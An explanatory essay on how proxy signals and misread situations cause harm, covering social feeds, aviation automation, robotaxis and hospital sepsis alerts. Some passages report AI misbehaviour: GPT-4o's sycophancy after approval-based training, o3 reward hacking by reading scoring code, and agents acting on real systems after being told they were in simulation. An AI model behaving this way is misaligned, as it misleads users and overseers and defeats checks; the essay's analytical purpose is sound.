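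Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3 per cent for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80 per cent probably describes outrage. People with the engagement feed overestimated how hostile their network was to the other party. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the university's two accounts contradict each other on whether they overestimated or underestimated it.

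The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, which counts against the idea that such feeds quickly make their users behave worse. The feed also apparently failed to increase the behaviour it was built to predict. Kellogg Insight adds that hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. A small, very active minority writes and promotes most of them, and counting likes and replies gives that minority far more weight than its size would.

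After the election, people with the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The reason is less clear, because Northwestern University describes a feed that also made toxic posts less likely to appear, whereas Kellogg Insight describes one that only made the loudest accounts less prominent. Bluesky's users lean to the left, and two months is a short time, so the result may not carry over to larger platforms.

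If the engagement signal is wrong, it would help to know which part is wrong. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the faulty part on X (formerly Twitter). In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American users and had a language model label the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or security. They then compared these with the values each user professed, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

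Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a milder mismatch. When users set up feeds ranked by their own values, the order of posts was unrelated to the order in their engagement-based feeds.

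Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the wrong signal. The posts people liked and reposted correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but the posts Democrats replied to did not (−0.07), perhaps because they were arguing with them. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but the code Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who argues with posts may therefore see more posts they disagree with.

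This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers had 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people, so if the 6.8 per cent refers to those, they had about 65 replies. They say nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gives the explanation some support. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). X then boosted the predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends, and he said ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X fixed much of the problem by changing which replies count most, while keeping engagement as its signal.

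Feeds can also affect outcomes that users' ratings of posts would not capture. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the effect seems to depend on the platform or the period.

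### Approval as a training signal

Chat assistants depend on a similar signal. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses with a mix of reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

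In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave an early assessment of why an update had made its model more sycophantic. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The other changes included how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the ratings-based reward.

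Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. It judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new model did well, as expected, because the test relied on much the same kind of approval that had shaped the training. A person whom the model encourages to quit a job may well click thumbs-up that evening, and the test would miss any regret that came after it ended.

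Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. None named sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it, so the company relied on the positive numbers and released the model. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

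Programming agents are scored by automatic tests, which are still a proxy for a working program, although their pass-or-fail results look much harder to game. Scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score is usually called reward hacking. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported finding reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks.

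In one attempt, o3 had to make a program faster, but its code looked up and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. METR suggested that the rates of cheating differed so much between the two sets of tasks because agents could read the scoring code in the research tasks and usually couldn't in the others. Newer models have replaced o3, so the percentages don't show how often current agents cheat. The difference between the two sets is more likely to last, since an agent that can read the test can optimise for it directly. Someone had to inspect the attempts to find these cases, because many of them would have passed as successes on score alone.

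### Checks and their limits

Anyone who knows the work can do the easiest check in an afternoon. They first write down the wanted outcome in words that don't refer to any data the organisation already has. For the health programme, it might be "patients stay healthier because a nurse helps them". They then list ways the proxy could change while the outcome stays the same. For example, costs fall when people can't get to a doctor, and replies rise when people are angry.

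Writing down the outcome can also show that prediction is the wrong task. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that an accurate forecast need not improve anyone's life. For example, a nurse's help may do little for a very sick patient but a lot for a healthier one. An observational study cited in the paper suggested that Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out had little or no effect on them. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-guided advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. To learn whether a component helps, an organisation has to measure outcomes with and without it.

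Writing down the outcome a component should serve won't settle a disagreement about what people ought to want. Someone reading a social media feed, the people they argue with there and the platform's shareholders may all name different outcomes, and no statistical test can show which one is right.

Comparing several proxies needs more data but can expose a problem before anyone has measured the outcome itself. Obermeyer and colleagues trained similar models to predict total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the patients with the top 3 per cent of scores when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. When the choice of proxy changes who gets help this much, there is reason to stop and find out which proxy is closer to need.

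The comparison doesn't always require a large database. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a measure called AEquity on the same three outcomes. AEquity needed records from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available, to identify the outcome that produced the least bias. A hospital could run a similar test before buying a score.

Agreement between two proxies is weak evidence that either is accurate if they share an error. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed conditions, so it also understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. In OpenAI's case, the thumbs-up clicks and the A/B test agreed because both recorded users' approval. A useful second proxy comes from a different source, such as a blood test or a survey some weeks later.

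A third approach is to test whether the score predicts something it should not. Psychologists call this a test of discriminant validity. For example, a questionnaire for depression should track depression better than it tracks anxiety. Coston develops a statistical version for algorithms that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The evaluator names one or more permissible proxies, Y₁ to Yₘ, and one impermissible outcome, Ỹ. For university admissions, the permissible proxies might be good grades and a job after graduation, and the impermissible outcome might be the applicant's gender.

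The test compares the algorithm's average loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions, on each outcome. It first recalibrates the score for each one, so that a difference in how common the outcomes are does not distort the comparison. The algorithm has discriminant validity if

E[loss on Ỹ] > E[loss on Yⱼ] for every j,

which means that it predicts the forbidden outcome worse than it predicts any of the permitted ones. The test starts from the assumption that this is false and lets an algorithm pass only if the data count strongly against that assumption. When Coston applied it to admissions, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race.

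An algorithm that doesn't pass may still be sound, because the sample may have been too small to tell. A pass is stronger evidence, but only about the outcome the evaluator named. The health-cost algorithm would probably have passed with cost as the permissible proxy and race as the impermissible outcome, since it predicted cost well and there was no reason for it to predict race better. It would probably have failed with illness as the permissible outcome and high cost as the impermissible one. An evaluator must already suspect that cost is the problem to set up the test that way, which is another reason to begin by writing down the wanted outcome.

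The last check is to have people examine a sample of cases by hand. This is slow, but it is the only one of these methods that directly checks whether the work went well. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a company that uses a language model to score its customer service transcripts. In their illustration, a score costs a cent and a human review costs 20 cents, which gives the company a reason to collect more scores instead of reviews. They prove that collecting more scores can't be relied on to identify the best service. For example, if the model scores long answers too highly, more scores will only make the company more confident in a service that gives long answers, even if another service is better.

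The choice of which cases to audit can bias the result, however many audits the company does. Suppose the scoring model marks 100 of 1,000 calls as doubtful. Reviewers check all 100 and find 50 bad ones. They also check a random 90 of the other 900 and find 9 bad ones. Of the 190 calls they checked, 59 were bad, or 31 per cent, which is far higher than the rate across all 1,000. Each call in the random sample stands for ten, so the right estimate is 50 + 90 = 140 bad calls, or 14 per cent. This correction, called inverse propensity weighting, divides each finding by the probability that the reviewers would check that call. It works only if every call has some chance of being checked. If the reviewers had checked only the doubtful calls, they would have missed an estimated 90 of the 140 bad ones.

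An audit can easily miss rare failures. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 random cases, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily users. Reviewers can recognise flattery in a transcript, but they can't see whether the user later regretted taking the advice, so some audits also need to follow up with users.

An organisation should also decide in advance what it will do if the reviewers' judgements conflict with the metrics. OpenAI's testers in effect carried out a small manual audit, but the company gave a favourable A/B test more weight than their doubts because nobody had decided beforehand how much those doubts should count.

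## Checking whether a component's picture of its situation is right

A component with a sensible goal can still do damage if it misreads its situation. Most components can't observe their situation directly, so they infer what is probably happening from a few readings and act accordingly.

Suppose a school's heating controller reads a single thermometer in the entrance hall. One January morning somebody props the front door open, and the thermometer falls to 12 degrees. The controller infers that the school is cold and turns up the boiler. The hall stays at 12 because the door is open, so the controller keeps the boiler on full, and the classrooms soon rise from 20 degrees to 27. The thermometer is accurate and heating a cold school is right, but the controller judges the whole school's temperature only from a hall that its heating can't warm while the door is open.

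This is what Woods means by a literal-minded machine. He points out that people also have a model of the machine, which can be wrong too. The caretaker may think the controller measures the temperature in the classrooms, and so look for a fault in the boiler. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Sidney Dekker and Woods argue that automation with a wrong model of its situation is most dangerous when it also has a lot of authority and shows people little of what it is doing. Their main example, the Boeing 737 MAX, met all three conditions. The heating controller is also wrong and silent, but it does not have much authority.

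### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor and mounted them higher and farther forward. In some rare conditions, such as the approach to a stall, the new engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.) According to a review of the aircraft by the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

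According to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), MCAS acted only when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was above a threshold, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots could reverse its commands with a thumb switch on the control column, but releasing the switch reset the software, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so several commands could add up to more than the pilots could counter by pulling back on the column, which moves a separate surface, the elevator.

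Pulling back on the column would normally also have stopped the stabiliser's motor, through a switch at the column's base. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, explain that the design disabled this switch while MCAS was active, because pilots would be pulling back in the conditions MCAS was meant for. Pulling back therefore stopped a runaway autopilot but not MCAS, and the pilots might not know which of the two was moving the stabiliser.

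Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left sensor gave a false high reading because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and alerts soon showed that the left and right instruments disagreed about airspeed and altitude. MCAS did not activate at first because the flaps were extended. The crew, who didn't know MCAS existed, then retracted the flaps, as crews normally do after take-off, which allowed it to activate.

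The captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations by correcting the stabiliser with the thumb switch each time. He then handed control to the first officer, apparently without mentioning the corrections. The first officer corrected too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea. On 10 March 2019 a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed with 157 people on board. The two accidents killed 346 people. Barshi and colleagues note that the Ethiopian crew supposedly did know about MCAS and how to disable it, though even pilots who know the procedure can struggle to take over from automation.

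The information on board was enough to show that MCAS's picture of the situation was wrong. As van Paassen and colleagues point out, a person watching the sensor's signal would have seen a high angle of attack from the start of the flight while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. That person would have concluded that the sensor was broken. MCAS did not compare the signal with anything else.

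This happened partly because the software's job had changed. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later modified it to also act at low speed, which made it much more aggressive. Boeing reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking in enough detail that they still applied. Some certification documents were out of date by the end, and none of those submitted to the FAA contained an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

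### Whether the automation failed

MCAS did not malfunction by the test described earlier, because a perfect implementation of its specification would have received the same false angle and issued the same commands. The Lion Air sensor did malfunction, so whether "the automation" failed depends on whether the sensor counts as part of it. Van Paassen and colleagues say that an engineer can reasonably exclude sensors from the definition, but that operators care about what the automation does for them and will regard any erroneous behaviour as its failure.

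Other researchers draw the boundary more widely than *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* does, to include what the crew can see. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main task of human-factors specialists is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed. The MAX had a problem of this kind. A message warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was meant to be standard on every aircraft, but the FAA found that it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. The display software malfunctioned, since it did not do what its designers intended, but it was a different component from the one that moved the tail.

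*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) points out that the idea of an automation failure becomes less useful as the system boundary expands, and favours allowing several definitions. That is sensible as long as people state which boundary they are using, because each suggests a different fix. Someone who looks only at the sensor will improve the repair shop's checks, someone who looks at the software will make it compare two sensors, and someone who includes the crew will change the alerts and training. The FAA required all of these. Better sensor repairs alone would still have let one sensor's false readings move the tail repeatedly, whatever their cause.

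### Patients whose treatment hid their risk

In decision support, a component can get the wrong picture from accurate records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, but this was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well.

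Suppose 8 per cent of the asthma patients died after intensive care, compared with 11 per cent of other patients, and 20 per cent of the asthma patients would have died if doctors had sent them home. The model correctly estimates

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 0.08,

but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 0.20.

The records contain almost no asthma patients whom doctors sent home, so they can't show how risky it would be to send such patients home. The researchers noticed the problem because this model's rules were readable. They decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients, since it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model that was about as accurate as the neural network, found the asthma effect again, and showed that doctors could remove it.

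If a hospital had used the asthma rule, its asthma patients would have died at a rate far above the prediction, and someone checking the model's accuracy might have noticed. Some harmful models are harder to catch. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients when doctors act on its predictions and still distinguish well between patients who do better and those who do worse.

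Suppose that patients with fast-growing tumours live for 6 months with radiotherapy and 3 without it, while patients with slow-growing tumours live for 12 months with it and 11 without. A model trained on past patients, who all received radiotherapy, predicts 6 months for the first group and 12 for the second. A hospital then decides to spare patients the treatment if the model predicts they will live less than 9 months. The patients with fast-growing tumours, who had the most to gain from radiotherapy, now live for 3 months instead of 6. The model still ranks them correctly below the others, and the gap between the groups has grown, so a check of how well it ranks patients would show no problem. The hospital would find the harm only by comparing survival with and without the treatment.

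### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After both cars set off, the Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked hard and steered right but still hit her, and its front wheel ran over her.

The taxi had stopped with the woman underneath. After a collision, Cruise's software would in many cases pull the car over out of traffic and in others keep it where it was, depending on features such as the impact's location and apparent severity. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software classified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the car began to do so a split second after stopping and might have continued for up to 100 feet. It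 dragged the woman about 20 feet and stopped with its rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

The software had inferred a minor side impact, and pulling over is a reasonable response to one. As with the pedestrian detector discussed earlier, whether the classification was a malfunction depends on what the specification required. Cruise called it a defect and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The updated version would have kept the car still.

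*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that one of the car's cameras had part of the woman's legs in view, but the software did not detect that the car was dragging her. A person looking at the same picture would probably have stopped the car. As on the Lion Air flight, the information was available but the component did not use it.

### What more data or a better model can fix

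When a component misreads a situation, training it on more data or replacing it with a more capable model works for some kinds of missing context. Cruise could add more examples of people lying on the ground near a car to its training data, and a better vision model might recognise legs at the edge of a picture. A current language model with access to all the data from the Lion Air flight could probably work out that the sensor was faulty.

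Some situations, however, look identical from where the component sits. Suppose that two situations, A and B, call for different actions but produce the same input x. Any component that chooses its action from x alone will do the same thing in both. If it has to act as though one of them were true, its chance of being wrong is at least

min(P(A | x), P(B | x)).

Suppose that when the school's hall thermometer reads 12 degrees, the building is cold on nine mornings out of ten, and on the tenth somebody has propped the door open. The best controller that reads only the current hall temperature turns up the boiler every time and is wrong one morning in ten. Ten more years of hall temperatures would only give a more precise estimate of that error rate, but a second thermometer elsewhere in the building, costing a few pounds, could remove most of the errors.

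The pneumonia records have a similar gap. Data from a thousand more hospitals that all send asthma patients to intensive care would not show how those patients would fare if treated at home. To find out, someone would need records from hospitals with a different practice, a randomised trial (which would be unethical here), or a doctor who could explain the pattern.

Software agents that have reason to doubt their picture of a situation can sometimes correct it by looking something up or asking a person, but they don't always do so. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation had acted on real outside systems, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Better judgement might have helped those models, because they had evidence to go on, but it would not help an agent whose real and simulated surroundings looked exactly alike.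 Restricting what an agent can reach is safer than relying on it to tell the difference.

### Listing what the component can't observe

To find these gaps before an accident, someone can take each action that the component may perform and write down the situation it is meant for. They then list the inputs that lead to the action and ask what else could produce the same inputs. This takes no special software and works for a rule as well as for a learned model. For the three cases above, the result would look something like this:

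| Component | What it received | Situation it acted for | Actual situation | What could have shown the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | A high angle from one sensor, with flaps up and autopilot off | An approaching stall | A normal climb with a faulty sensor | The other sensor, or the aircraft's steady climb |
| Pneumonia model | Records of patients' illnesses and whether they died | Asthma patients who would be safe at home | Asthma patients who survived because of intensive care | A record of where each patient received treatment |
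| Cruise taxi | Sensor data that resembled a side impact | A side collision | A woman under the car | A person looking at the camera pictures |

The people who do the work should help write the list, because they know things a programmer may not. For example, a doctor who treats pneumonia knows where asthma patients go, and a mechanic knows how sensors come back from repair.

The list will still be incomplete because it depends on what people can imagine. Van Paassen and colleagues note that designers rely on stories and imagined scenarios. They give the example of a device that opens the cockpit door of a 737 MAX if the cabin loses pressure. When a panel blew out of one of these aircraft in flight, the door opened as intended but hit a lavatory door and blocked it, which the device's designers presumably hadn't foreseen.

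The list can then become a statement of the component's operating conditions, which are easier to write for some settings than for others. Van Paassen and colleagues contrast a lift, which runs in a shaft that people keep clear and stops at a fixed number of floors, with a car in street traffic, where almost anything can appear. Hospitals fall in between. A model that predicts sepsis can do well at one hospital and poorly at another, so its operating conditions should cover the kind of patients and the usual treatment as well as the format of the data.

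Something has to check that the conditions hold, as with the self-driving car in heavy rain. MCAS checked that the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, but not that the angle-of-attack reading was plausible. The taxi could pull over safely only if nobody was under it, and it had no reliable way to check that. Someone also has to review the conditions whenever the component's job changes, as it did when Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds.

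### Independent sensors and tests with false inputs

A second sensor can expose a false reading from the first. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The software can detect the disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong, so it must ignore both.

The benefit of using two sensors depends on how independent they are. Suppose each gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors will be wrong on one flight in 10 billion. But if one failure in every hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, such as a repair shop that mis-calibrates every sensor it handles, both will be wrong on about one flight in 10 million, a thousand times as often. Designers can easily overestimate how independent the sensors are. Woods reports that a re-analysis of aviation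 incidents by Rayo and colleagues found that complex automation can conceal links that make apparently redundant parts fail together.

The checks can also let false data through. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the electronics on Qantas flight 72 sent some data with the wrong label. The resulting errors in the angle-of-attack data were brief enough to get past the validation step.

Testing with false and unfamiliar inputs can show what a component does when its picture of its situation is wrong. The result can depend on where the tester introduces the error. MCAS's designers and test pilots expected crews to treat an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser and follow the usual checklist. A test that only moves the stabiliser looks like a runaway stabiliser. A test that feeds in a false angle of attack also shakes the control column and sets off airspeed and altitude alerts, as happened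 on the Lion Air flight. The NTSB (2019), the American accident investigation board, found that the assumptions used to certify the aircraft did not match the experience of crews who faced several alerts at once.

Ordinary operation is a poor substitute for testing when the dangerous situation is rare. Cruise estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such events occur at random, an average of one every λ miles, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−n/λ). To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, a company would have to drive about 3λ miles, or 30 million to 300 million. A simulation can place a person under the car on its first run, but only if someone thinks to simulate that situation. Cruise ran extensive simulations of comparable situations in the three weeks after the collision,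 when it knew what to look for.

Some developers add a detector that flags any input unlike the training data. This could have helped with the Cruise collision. But such a detector is least useful when the actual situation closely resembles the one the designers had in mind, so it would probably not have caught the other two failures. A patient with asthma and pneumonia is not unusual, and MCAS was built to respond to high angle-of-attack readings.

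### When a component should abstain

A component that may be wrong about its situation can sometimes decline to act and leave the decision to a person. Let q be the probability that its picture is wrong, L the loss if it acts on a wrong picture, and c the cost of abstaining. If acting on a correct picture costs nothing, it should abstain whenever

qL > c.

Suppose a taxi blocks a lane for two minutes while it waits for a remote operator to look at its cameras, and we count this harm as 1. If driving off with someone underneath counts as 100,000, the car should wait unless the probability that someone is there is below 1 in 100,000. If the software estimates a 99.9 per cent probability that no one is there, the remaining risk is 1 in 1,000, so the car should still wait. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* similarly recommends that the car should have waited for remote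 confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

The component usually calculates q from the same inputs that misled it, so q can be wrong too. The taxi misclassified the collision, so a rule that applied only when the software recognised a crash with a pedestrian might not have applied that night. A rule to wait after any collision would not have depended on the classification. Similarly, MCAS could not have detected from one sensor's steady readings that the sensor was faulty. It needed to compare them with the second sensor's readings.

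Abstaining also causes problems, and people may not accept them often. A stationary taxi can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance, and a score that is withheld for every difficult patient gives doctors little help with the cases where they most want it. Without MCAS, the 737 MAX does not meet the rules on how its controls should feel, but switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree is tolerable because airliners rarely fly in the conditions where this matters.

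Because both angle-of-attack sensors could still be wrong in the same way, Boeing also limited what MCAS can do. It now commands the nose down only once each time it detects a high angle of attack, and it stops moving the stabiliser before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft by pulling back on the column.

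## Measuring alerts in the workflow that receives them

When a component leaves a decision to a person, its message has to reach the right person in time, and false alarms have to be rare enough that people keep paying attention. Hospital sepsis alerts are a good example because researchers have measured them in unusual detail.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many less serious illnesses.

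Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a new score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30 per cent chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and when a score reaches it, an alert prompts a doctor or nurse to consider sepsis. They may examine the patient again, order blood tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert.

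### Epic's two sepsis models

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The study measured the model's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Version 1 had an AUC of 0.63, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

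At a threshold of 6, the model produced alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalisations but missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had given most of these septic patients antibiotics promptly anyway. The other 183, about one in every 38 patients flagged, had not received timely antibiotics.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the two AUC figures mainly to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic took its cases from billing records and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened. This proxy label leaves out any sepsis the clinicians missed. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by treating it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) found a median warning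 time of zero minutes at two emergency departments in Houston.

In 2022 Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model, which uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital tune it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 health organisations still used version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found that version 2 did better than version 1 in all four. To compare the health systems, the study set each threshold so that the model flagged 60 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis.

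| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per true alert, looking 12 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Michigan would have missed more septic patients if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have received more false alerts at Michigan's threshold of 14. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so tuning does not remove the need to choose a threshold locally. The model did better where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay is harder to predict.

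The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts therefore came in time for 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or about 42 per cent of Michigan's septic patients.

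### Why most alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false alerts when the condition is rare. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of a sepsis prediction model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of the hospitalisations. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left 87.6 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

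Out of 10,000 hospitalisations, 330 would involve sepsis, and the model would flag 62 per cent of those, or about 205. It would also flag 12.4 per cent of the other 9,670, or about 1,199. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that turn out to be true, is therefore 205 out of 1,404. As a formula,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

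= (0.62 × 0.033) / (0.62 × 0.033 + 0.124 × 0.967) ≈ 0.146.

Tuttle and colleagues report 14.5 per cent from the unrounded figures, or about six false alerts for every true one.

Raising the sepsis model's specificity would improve its positive predictive value (PPV) more than raising its sensitivity, because few of the patients have sepsis. If the model flagged every septic patient and its specificity stayed the same, the PPV would rise only to 22 per cent. Raising the specificity to 95 per cent without changing the sensitivity would bring it to 30 per cent.

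The same threshold can also work very differently from one group of patients to another. Among patients over 69 in the Boston study, 7 per cent developed sepsis, but the model also flagged about a third of those who didn't, so its PPV was 13.7 per cent. Among patients under 34, less than 1 per cent developed sepsis and the PPV was 22.9 per cent, but the model caught only 35 per cent of sepsis cases in this group, compared with 67 per cent in the older one.

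An alert with a low PPV can still be useful. An alert at these hospitals raised a patient's estimated probability of sepsis from about 3 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a 15 per cent chance of a deadly illness is worth a few minutes of a nurse's time. Whether six false alerts for each true one are too many depends on how long each takes to check and whether staff receive more than six in practice.

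### Counting patients or counting alerts

The figures from Boston so far count each hospitalisation once. For each one, Tuttle and colleagues took the patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient did not develop sepsis. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 by this method.

This method favors the model. Suppose a patient's score triggers a false alert on Monday and a correct one on Thursday, six hours before sepsis begins. The nurses have dealt with two alerts, but the method counts one success and discards Monday's alert. It also selects the eight hours using the time sepsis began, which nobody on the ward knows in advance. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for only 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19 scores, so they had little time to trigger a false alert.

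The researchers then analysed the same hospitalisations hour by hour. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

Suppose a ward has 30 patients and 2 per cent of their scores reach the threshold. The model calculates 2,880 scores a day, so the ward gets about 29 alerts in a twelve-hour shift. If 4 per cent of alerts are true, that is about one per shift. At five minutes each, the 29 alerts take up nearly two and a half hours of nursing time.

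Hospitals usually reduce this burden by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The model's scores were the same, but muting had changed which alerts staff would receive.

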